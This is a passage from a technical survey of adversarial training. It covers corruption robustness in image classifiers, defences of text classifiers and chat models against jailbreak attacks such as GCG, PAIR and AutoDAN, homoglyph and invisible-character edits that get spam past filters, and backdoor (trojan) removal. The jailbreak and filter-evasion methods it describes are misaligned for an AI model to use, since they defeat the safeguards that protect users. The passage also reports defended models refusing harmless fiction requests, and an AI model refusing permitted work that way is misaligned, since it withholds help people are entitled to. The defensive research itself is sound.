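Like adversarial training, the low-pass filter improves accuracy under noise and blur and reduces it under fog and contrast. The filter also gives higher average accuracy than adversarial training and loses less accuracy on clean images. Reduced use of fine detail could therefore explain much of adversarial training's effect on this benchmark, but probably not all of it, since the adversarially trained network scored 8 points higher than the filtered one under shot noise.

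The prediction for blur is only partly correct. Adversarial training raised accuracy under glass blur by 23 points and under Gaussian blur by 9, but lowered it slightly under defocus and motion blur.

Frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than low-frequency waves, because fine detail carries little of a natural image's content. Two corruptions with the same frequency profile can also look quite different, since the profile leaves out how the waves line up.

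The effect also varies between networks. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured networks' sensitivity to each frequency from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The frequencies to which networks were most sensitive depended on the dataset, training method and architecture, so a pattern seen on CIFAR-10 may not hold on ImageNet.

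### Gains on CIFAR-10-C and losses on ImageNet-C

Ford and colleagues reported that adversarial training improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. A year later, Rusak and colleagues found large losses on ImageNet-C with two adversarially trained networks that other groups had built. Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary network, then that of the adversarially trained one, in per cent:

| Test | All corruptions | Fog | Contrast |
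|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet | 76.3 → 80.9 | 90.4 → 72.7 | 92.2 → 77.0 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 39.2 → 29.1 | 45.8 → 5.8 | 39.1 → 7.8 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 | 45.0 → 35.0 | 49.1 → 4.6 | 42.8 → 9.3 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also had extra denoising layers, so the comparison for that network is not exact.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 75.6% for the L∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with the largest drops under brightness changes (88% to 27%) and added stripes (88% to 40%). The drop was smaller for an L2-trained network, from 89.8% to 87.0%.

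The studies agree about fog and contrast on photographs, where adversarial training did harm every time. They disagree about the overall effect.

### Why the results conflict

One possible cause of the conflicting results is how researchers average across corruptions, because the same network can look better on one average and worse on another. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had almost 4 points higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than the ordinary network, yet its mean corruption error worsened from 100 to 108. This score divides the network's error rate on each corruption by a baseline's and averages the ratios. They used the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Under brightness changes, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6. Under glass blur, it fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. The score therefore gives more weight to a loss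 of 8 points on an easy corruption than to a gain of 23 points on a hard one.

This cannot explain the results in the table above, since both studies averaged plain accuracies. But two of the fifteen corruptions, fog and contrast, account for about half of the total loss on ImageNet-C for both networks. Without them, the ResNet-50 still loses about 6 points.

**Clean accuracy.** Most of the remaining loss can be traced to ordinary mistakes. Accuracy on corrupted images equals clean accuracy minus the drop that corruption causes, and adversarial training reduces both. The first two pairs of rows below come from Yin and colleagues and from Rusak and colleagues. All figures are in per cent or percentage points:

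| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.3 | 77.3 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 87.3 | 81.0 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.2 | 39.2 | 36.0 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 60.5 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary (ResNet-18) | 95.1 | 74.6 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small L2 budget | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary (ResNet-18) | 86.6 | 47.5 | 39.1 |
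| ImageNet-100, small L2 budget | 86.3 | 48.4 | 37.9 |

Adversarial training made both networks less sensitive to corruption on average. On CIFAR-10, the average drop in accuracy caused by corruption shrank by almost 13 points while clean accuracy fell by 9, so accuracy on corrupted images rose. On ImageNet, the drop shrank by less than 5 points while clean accuracy fell by almost 15, so accuracy on corrupted images fell.

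Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget should reduce clean accuracy less, and the networks that researchers had been testing were trained to resist attacks, without considering corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a series of networks with different budgets and found that the budget alone can determine whether adversarial training helps or hurts accuracy on corrupted images. A ResNet-18 without adversarial training had 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. L∞ training at the usual 8/255 lowered this slightly to 73.8%, while training at 1/255 raised it to 82.7%.

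However, the perturbation size alone doesn't determine whether accuracy on corrupted images rises or falls. Ford and colleagues also trained their network with 8/255, and it gained 4.6 points. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to a larger architecture and other training settings.

The last four rows of the table show Kireev and colleagues' best L2 results. With the budget tuned for each dataset, corruption accuracy rose by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.9 on ImageNet-100, while clean accuracy hardly fell on either. On ImageNet-100, a small budget avoided the heavy losses that Rusak and colleagues found on ImageNet but produced little gain. Kireev and colleagues do not establish why the benefit is so much smaller on large photographs.

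### Choosing a budget for corruptions

The best budget depends on the corruption. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with nine L2 budgets, six of which appear here with accuracies in per cent:

| L2 budget in training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
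| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy under fog and low contrast at every budget, even the smallest. The loss under low contrast may occur because the remaining differences between pixels are as small as the changes the network has learned to ignore. Average accuracy across corruptions peaks at a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual L2 budget, so a developer who picks the network most robust to attacks will pick a poor one for corruptions.

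At a budget of 0.1, the L2 ball allowed in training contains almost none of the corruptions. Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has an average L2 length of 2.2 at the mildest setting and 5.3 at the harshest. The geometric guarantee that explains some transfer between norm attacks therefore can't explain improved robustness to these corruptions. The noise formula explains it better, because moving the decision boundary slightly farther from an image in the worst direction also reduces errors from random changes many times longer than that shift.

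About two-thirds of the total gain comes from the three noise corruptions, in line with that formula. Average accuracy on them rose from 52.9% to 81.6%, while the average over the other twelve rose from 80.1% to 83.8%. Among those twelve, the losses under fog and contrast partly offset large gains under glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Adversarial training with a very small budget acts much like a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Kireev and colleagues tuned such a penalty separately, but training with it reached only 78.3%. The gain from adversarial training must therefore involve more than a smaller gradient at the training images.

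They tuned the budget on the same fifteen corruptions that they used for testing, so those corruptions were not strictly unseen. To check whether this affected the results, they chose the budget again using the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. On both datasets, the L2 budget stayed the same. For L∞ training on ImageNet-100, the budget changed but the test accuracy did not.

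Small budgets also made the networks' confidence more reliable. The average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points after L2 training.

### A cheaper perceptual variant

The advantage of L2 over L∞ training suggested that a distance closer to human perception might do better still. Perceptual adversarial training limits how much an altered image changes the outputs of a network's layers, but it has to search for an image that produces the harmful outputs. Kireev and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), works as follows:

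1. Run an image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and the outputs of selected layers.
2. Change each of these directly, by a fixed L2 length in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss under all of these changes together.

There may be no image that would produce such layer outputs, so the network trains against some impossible changes as well as possible ones. In return, one gradient step is enough, with no projection onto a perceptual ball.

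RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, compared with 83.4% and 48.4% for L2 training. Three repeats on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the small gain there is probably real. Almost all of that gain came from the noise corruptions. The older perceptual method did worse on CIFAR-10-C, at 80.6% in one of the paper's tables and 82.4% in another.

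### Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

Xie and colleagues introduced AdvProp in 2020 to keep the benefit of adversarial examples without losing clean accuracy. Clean and adversarial images can differ in the mean and variance that batch normalisation uses, so AdvProp gives each group its own normalisation layers and shares the other weights between them. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

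In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, AdvProp had 94.7% clean accuracy, compared with 93.3% for plain L∞ training and 95.1% for an ordinary network. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.9%, almost the same as the 82.7% for plain L∞ training with a tuned perturbation budget. AdvProp's separate batch-norm layers therefore did little for average robustness to corruptions once the budget was tuned.

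They may matter more for fog. AdvProp's accuracy under fog was 88.2%, close to the ordinary network's 88.5% and well above the 77.5% of L2 training. One of the printed figures for AdvProp is probably wrong, because the fifteen accuracies average 83.2% instead of 82.9%. Even if the whole error is in the fog figure, the correct figure would still be about 83%. AdvProp was less accurate than L2 training under Gaussian noise, at 77.0% compared with 83.4%. Under contrast changes, accuracy still fell from 76.4% to 68.6%.

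### Noise and augmentation as alternatives

Training with random noise is much simpler than adversarial training, but its effect on corruption accuracy depends heavily on how many of the images get noise. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%. Adding it to only half the images in each batch raised accuracy to 85.0%, higher than every form of adversarial training they tested without other augmentation. The difference was larger on ImageNet-100-C, where accuracy was 46.7% with noise on all images and 55.2% with noise on half.

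A network trained only on noisy images can overfit to the amount of noise. The network trained with σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level, and its loss was higher on images with less noise. In high dimensions, random noise with a fixed σ nearly always has the same length, so training on it does little to prepare the network for smaller changes. An adversarial attack can make a change of any size up to its limit, and L2 adversarial training did not have this problem.

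The comparison favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions and closely resembles two others. On the twelve CIFAR-10-C corruptions other than noise, training with noise on half the images scores 83.9% and L2 adversarial training scores 83.8%, so the two are equally good on this benchmark for a defender who does not expect noise in particular.

On full ImageNet, noise is clearly better than the adversarial training that Rusak and colleagues tested. They took an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained it further with noise on half the images, using σ = 0.5:

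| ResNet-50 (accuracy in %) | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial noise, local patterns, and Stylized ImageNet | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

The adversarial noise rows come from a method between random noise and PGD. A small second network learns a distribution of noise that causes the classifier as many errors as possible, while the classifier learns to resist it. In the simpler version, the second network draws each pixel's noise independently, so it can choose how the noise is distributed but cannot fit a pattern to a particular image. Accuracy under fog fell only from 46% to 44%, whereas it collapsed after L∞ training. Leaving half of each batch clean may also have helped.

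AugMix does better than either form of noise alone on corruptions other than noise. The variety of its alterations seems to avoid the trade-off between high and low frequencies. Yin and colleagues saw the same with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image alterations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. It scored 86.1% on CIFAR-10-C and raised accuracy from 90.0% to 94.6% under fog and from 82.3% to 95.3% under contrast changes.

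How far this counts as generalisation depends on how closely the training alterations resemble the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterising, one of AugMix's operations, looks much like JPEG damage. Yin and colleagues trained networks on every available CIFAR-10-C corruption except the one used for testing. These networks were more accurate than the ordinary network on the omitted corruption in 12 of 13 cases, but several corruptions closely resemble others in the set. For example, speckle noise resembles shot noise, and defocus blur resembles Gaussian blur. Fog does not closely resemble any of the others, and accuracy on it rose by less than 1 percentage point.

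Adding adversarial training to augmentation can improve corruption accuracy further. The strongest version of AugMix penalises the network for giving different predictions for different mixtures of the same image. With this penalty, Kireev and colleagues obtained 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on ImageNet-100-C. Adding RLAT raised these to 89.6% and 61.1%, but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 88.4% to 87.1%. This gain is much smaller than the gain from AugMix itself, so a developer concerned only with corruptions would start with augmentation.

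Results on ImageNet-C also depend on whether the images are compressed. The published images were saved as JPEGs after the corruption was applied, while some researchers apply the corruptions in memory, without this compression. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network that got 57% of images right under the heaviest Gaussian noise in memory, but only 10% on the published files. Under the heaviest fog, noise training lowered accuracy by 11 points in memory and by less than 3 on the published files, where the ordinary network was already less accurate than it was in memory.

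### Later tests and large pretrained networks

A later result on full ImageNet supports Rusak and colleagues. In Kaufmann and colleagues' 2023 tests, the L2-trained ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 89.0, worse than the 76.7 of an ordinary ResNet-50.

Kireev and colleagues' results also mean that newer studies of unseen corruptions, such as *Generalist++*, need an adversarially trained baseline with a budget tuned for corruptions to make a fair comparison. A method may outperform training at 8/255 only because it preserves clean accuracy, which a smaller budget also does.

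ImageNet-C is no longer a reliable test of unseen corruptions for large networks pretrained on web images, because web datasets already contain similar images (*LAION-C*). Adversarial training can add little on a corruption that the network already handles, and the gains on CIFAR-10-C came from small networks that were not trained on such images.

Even for small networks, the gains did not extend to other natural changes. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Accuracy was 33.2% both with and without L2 adversarial training. On ImageNet-A, which contains difficult photographs with features such as unusual backgrounds, accuracy was 5.5% with L2 training and 5.9% without.

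## Unseen attacks on text classifiers and language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD's small changes to pixel brightness have no direct equivalent in text, because an attacker has to replace whole letters or tokens. An attacker choosing a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁴⁵ options.

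No norm measures whether two texts have the same meaning, either. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing nearly every word. Researchers therefore usually define a threat model for text by listing the permitted edits or naming an attack procedure.

A spam filter, like an image classifier, fails by giving the wrong label. A chat model fails when it complies with a harmful request, and a prompt that causes this is called a jailbreak. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) count an attack on a classifier as successful if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. For a chat model, they use a second language model to judge whether the reply answers the harmful question. *Position* (2025) argues that problems such as jailbreaking are less clearly defined than the older problems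 with classifiers, and harder to solve and evaluate.

### Held-out edits to spam messages

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested a spam filter on types of edit left out of its training. They built the filter from BERT, a language model often used for classification, and 67,010 text messages. Six of their nine edits are visible, such as a misplaced space or a deleted letter. The other three, which a reader can't see, are characters with no width, homoglyphs (letters from another alphabet that look the same), and control characters that reverse the display order.

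They compared three versions of the filter. The first had no adversarial training. For the second, they added altered copies of 10% of the training spam, made by inserting letters or invisible characters. The third trained on all nine edits. The figures are the percentage of spam messages detected:

| Edit to the test message | No adversarial training | Trained on two edits | Trained on all nine |
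|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Inserted letter (one of the two) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible character (one of the two) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Inserted space | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Lookalike symbol, such as 0 for o | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replaced word | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Homoglyph | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |
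| Reversed display order | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |

Salman and colleagues class the five held-out visible edits with inserted letters. On these five, the filter trained on two edits came within 2.3 points of the filter trained on all nine. They class homoglyphs and reversed order as structurally different, and the gaps for these were 19.8 and 4.0 points respectively. They conclude that protection carries over within a class of edits but only partly between classes.

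The small gaps within the class are weaker evidence than they look, because the untrained filter already detected at least 94% of spam with visible edits and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison divides the gain from training on two edits by the gain from training on all nine. This ratio is 66% for homoglyphs, 66% for reversed order, 50% for inserted spaces and above 90% for the other four held-out edits. By this measure, the protection carried over to homoglyphs better than to inserted spaces. Homoglyphs are still the greater danger in practice, because a fifth of the spam altered this way got through.

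The classes are also debatable. Invisible characters and homoglyphs both exploit the way computers encode text, so the training did include something related to homoglyphs. When Salman and colleagues sent altered messages between real phones, homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact but reversed-order characters did not, so homoglyphs are the only cross-class edit a spammer could use.

These tests are closer to a corruption benchmark than to a PGD attack, because Salman and colleagues altered the test messages in advance and did not search for new edits against each retrained filter. A spammer who could query the retrained filter might find edits that work better.

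Training on all nine edits also raised the share of legitimate messages the filter flagged from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, about one in seven flagged messages would be legitimate, up from one in eighteen.

Combining filters of different designs improved detection further. Salman and colleagues added two ordinary classifiers to the BERT filter trained on two edits, and flagged a message if any of the three did. Detection of homoglyph spam rose from 79.7% to about 90% (they report both 88.6% and 91.4%). But one of the added classifiers flags 2.9% of legitimate messages by itself, so the combination must flag at least that many.

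### Training on perturbed embeddings

For a chat model, searching for a harmful prompt at every training step is very expensive. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the search through real text. A language model first converts each token vᵢ into a list of numbers, its embedding E(vᵢ). These numbers can change by small amounts, so a gradient attack works on them much as it does on pixels. The attacked prompt is

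E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token

For the model Mistral-7B, ε was 5% of the average length of an embedding. The attack takes ten steps towards making a particular harmful reply ŷ more likely. Training then minimises three terms:

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

The first term makes a safe reply y to the attacked prompt more likely, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The safe reply was always "Sorry, I can't do that". The third term trains the model to give useful replies yᵤ to ordinary prompts xᵤ, because earlier work had found that models could otherwise learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT. They also limit how far training can push the first two terms, because models stopped answering harmless requests when these terms were pushed too far.

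Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model's preference for the safe reply over the harmful one:

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

Here p₀ is the model before training. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so it trains the model towards a fixed shift instead of the largest possible one, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2.

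The test attacks all used real text, which neither method had trained on. GCG adds an optimised string to the prompt, AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied jailbreaks, and ICL fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. R2D2 is an older method that trains on GCG itself:

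| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | ICL | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no extra training | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, no extra training | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
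| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

Training on embeddings clearly helped against attacks in real text, but unevenly. CAT protected Mistral-7B from three of the four attacks but did little against PAIR. R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, but PAIR succeeded against it on 60% of requests (40% elsewhere in the paper). The test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and small differences mean little.

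The improvement comes from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with the CAPO loss but without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, although the p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models.

Overlap between the training perturbations and the test attacks cannot explain this transfer. A perturbed embedding generally matches no real token, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, so the training perturbations include essentially none of the test attacks. Similarly, adversarial training with a very small L2 budget improved robustness to image corruptions far outside that budget. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) seeks an explanation by studying a much simpler model, a linear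 transformer trained on regression problems.

In another theoretical result, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on added strings of one length protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. This resembles robustness to a larger budget in the same norm, and does not cover a different type of attack. *MixAT* broadens the training by adding some attacks in real text to attacks on embeddings, much as joint training combines norms for images.

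A narrow set of training prompts can undo some of the protection. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that models learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. They therefore reworded the harmful requests politely, without any optimisation. Mistral-7B complied with 42.5% of these before CAT and 15% after it. Gemma-2B complied with 5% before CAPO and 10% after it. That is a difference of only two requests, but there is no sign that the training helped.

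### Training on hidden activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, move the attack further into the network. They split the network into an early part f, which turns the input into hidden activations, and a later part g, which turns those into an answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations between the two:

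min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ, with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The later layers of a network represent concepts more compactly than the raw input does. Casper and colleagues reasoned that a small change to the activations in those layers could trigger a failure even when nobody knows an input that would. As with RLAT on images, some of the perturbed activations could not be produced by any input.

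Casper and colleagues first tried LAT on images, using a ResNet-50 and 18 held-out attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. They trained networks with each method at several budgets and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. LAT enlarged the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training made most networks less robust to the held-out attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found the opposite, but Casper and colleagues trained for only one epoch, starting from an ordinary network.

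LAT's advantage was much smaller for text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured, then tested it on passages people wrote to fool such classifiers. None of the training methods used altered text. LAT improved the trade-off by only 1.1% more than training on perturbed embeddings.

Even this small gain may be slightly overstated. LAT is sensitive to which layer it perturbs, and Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance. The only robustness tests they describe use the held-out attacks and the trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in the network beforehand. If they used these results to choose the layer, the attacks were not strictly unseen.

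Casper and colleagues also tried to remove trojans from the chat model Llama-2-7B without training on the triggers. LAT worked better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of both methods made the trojans harder to remove. They did not test jailbreaks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version of LAT that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours, as CAT does.

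### Model size and new attacks

Size alone does not reliably make language models robust. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on six tasks, then attacked them by adding strings to the text. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

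They then trained the classifiers adversarially, generating 200 new attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

After training on GCG, models of every size also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds its string in the same place. Training on random strings gave less protection against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less.

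Moving the attack within the text was a harder test. Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers on GCG strings at the end of a message and tested them on strings placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their protection, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, though they ran this test only once because of its cost. The attack method was the same in each case, so a classifier can learn to resist a string at the end of a message without learning to resist such strings elsewhere in the text.

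More adversarial training also increased the computation an attacker needed, but less than proportionally. On the spam task, doubling the computation for training less than doubled what an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. The defender fared worse when the attack or its position was new, but better as models grew larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack, though the trend would have to continue well beyond the model sizes they tested.

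### Refusing harmless requests

A chat model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so a defence must also be tested on harmless requests. The result depends on which requests are used. After CAT, Zephyr-7B answered 99% of Xhonneux and colleagues' short list of harmless requests but refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions. The original model refused none of those questions, and R2D2 refused 308.

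*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a defence that selects and rescales a small number of a model's attention heads, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Its authors trained it on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG attacks, or all three. All figures are in per cent:

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Benign requests passed | Over-refusal |
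|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |
| Plain requests only | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG attacks only | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |

Training on undisguised requests worked almost as well as training on all three types. This suggests that the defence learns to recognise harmful content more than particular disguises. But the rejection rate is an average over attacks, so it could hide a weakness against one of them. The model also refused about 10% of requests in the over-refusal test, whichever examples it had trained on.

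*CHASE* (2026) trains a model against a second model, which learns by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests without templates. This protected against more types of attack than training on fixed templates did. But the defended model also refused many harmless requests involving fiction, role play or games, which are common disguises for jailbreaks.

The model still refuses fictional requests when they are harmless, an error that resembles the excessive invariance of some image classifiers. Tests that use only plain harmless questions would not reveal this error, because the refusals depend on the fictional framing.

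## How weight decay acts on a classifier's robustness

Weight decay only penalises large weights. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't change the inputs a model trains on, so it isn't obvious why it should make a classifier harder to fool. In 2018, Galloway and colleagues proposed an explanation for the case of logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, by treating weight decay and adversarial training as two changes to the same loss.

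### Scaling the loss and shifting the data

Logistic regression computes the score wᵀx + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so the score times the true label y is positive when the answer is right. Training minimises the average of

ζ(y(wᵀx + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This loss is close to zero for confident correct answers and 0.693 on the decision boundary, and it rises almost linearly for confident wrong answers.

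If d(x) is the signed Euclidean distance from x to the boundary, the score equals the length of the weight vector times that distance:

wᵀx + b = ‖w‖₂ · d(x)

The loss is therefore ζ(‖w‖₂ · y d(x)). Adding a penalty λ‖w‖₂ makes the norm smaller, which rescales the loss. An L2 attacker with budget ε instead moves x straight towards the boundary, to x′ = x − εy w/‖w‖₂. Substituting x′ gives

y(wᵀx′ + b) = y(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖₂ = ‖w‖₂ · (y d(x) − ε)

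Adversarial training thus subtracts ε from every point's distance and leaves the scale alone. For example, take w = (3, 4), which has norm 5, and a correctly classified point at distance 0.4:

| Case | Norm | Distance | Norm × distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Smaller weights | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Attack, ε = 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Attack, ε = 0.6 | 5 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 1.313 |

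Smaller weights and a mild attack both raise this point's loss while leaving it correctly classified, so it continues to influence training. The stronger attack pushes the point across the decision boundary, which rescaling the weights can never do.

Galloway and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works only for small perturbations, because a large ε puts all the data on the wrong side of the decision boundary and makes training unstable. But crossing the current boundary isn't a problem in itself, because the resulting high loss makes the optimiser move the boundary away from the data. Training runs into difficulty when no boundary can stay ε away from most points of both classes. Setting every weight to zero, which gives a loss of 0.693 on every point, may then achieve a lower loss than any useful classifier.

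They also warned that a large ε could teach the model to prefer wrong answers, but this cannot happen at the minimum of the loss. Because ζ is convex, the average loss is at least ζ of the average attacked score. If the clean scores times their labels average zero or less, the attack makes that average negative, and the loss exceeds 0.693, which is the loss of a model with all weights set to zero.

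Their penalty is the norm itself, whereas standard weight decay penalises its square. For logistic regression, both penalties produce the same range of non-zero solutions, but at different values of λ. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) make the same point about a related classifier in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. When the penalty is strong, however, penalising the norm can make all the weights exactly zero, while penalising its square only makes them very small.

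### Dual norms

FGSM, the strongest L∞ attack on a linear classifier, lowers the score times the label by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore puts the L1 norm of the weights inside the loss, while L1 weight decay puts it outside:

ζ(y(wᵀx + b) − ε‖w‖₁) compared with ζ(y(wᵀx + b)) + λ‖w‖₁

For w = (3, 4), the L1 norm is 7. With ε and λ both at 0.1, the loss of the example point is 0.241 under adversarial training and 0.827 with L1 decay. For a point ten times as far from the boundary, the attack adds almost nothing to the loss, but the decay penalty still adds 0.7. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this an advantage of adversarial training, because the penalty can disappear once the model is confident. Galloway and colleagues replied that it disappears only for confident, correct predictions, which are possible only when ε is small. For badly misclassified points the loss is nearly linear,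 so the two penalties have almost the same effect.

A similar penalty arises for any norm. The dual of a norm, written ‖w‖_*, is the largest value of wᵀδ over all changes δ of size at most 1. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that, for any convex loss ℓ that falls as the score improves, the worst loss under an attack of size ε is

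ℓ(y wᵀx − ε‖w‖_*)

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) also concludes, from upper and lower bounds on the training objective, that adversarial training of a linear classifier penalises the dual norm. The dual norm also gives the distance to the boundary as the attacker measures it, which is the size of the score divided by ‖w‖_*. For the example point, with a score of 2:

| Attack norm | Dual norm | Value for w = (3, 4) | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
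|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 7 | 0.29 |
| L2 | L2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| L1 | L∞ | 4 | 0.50 |

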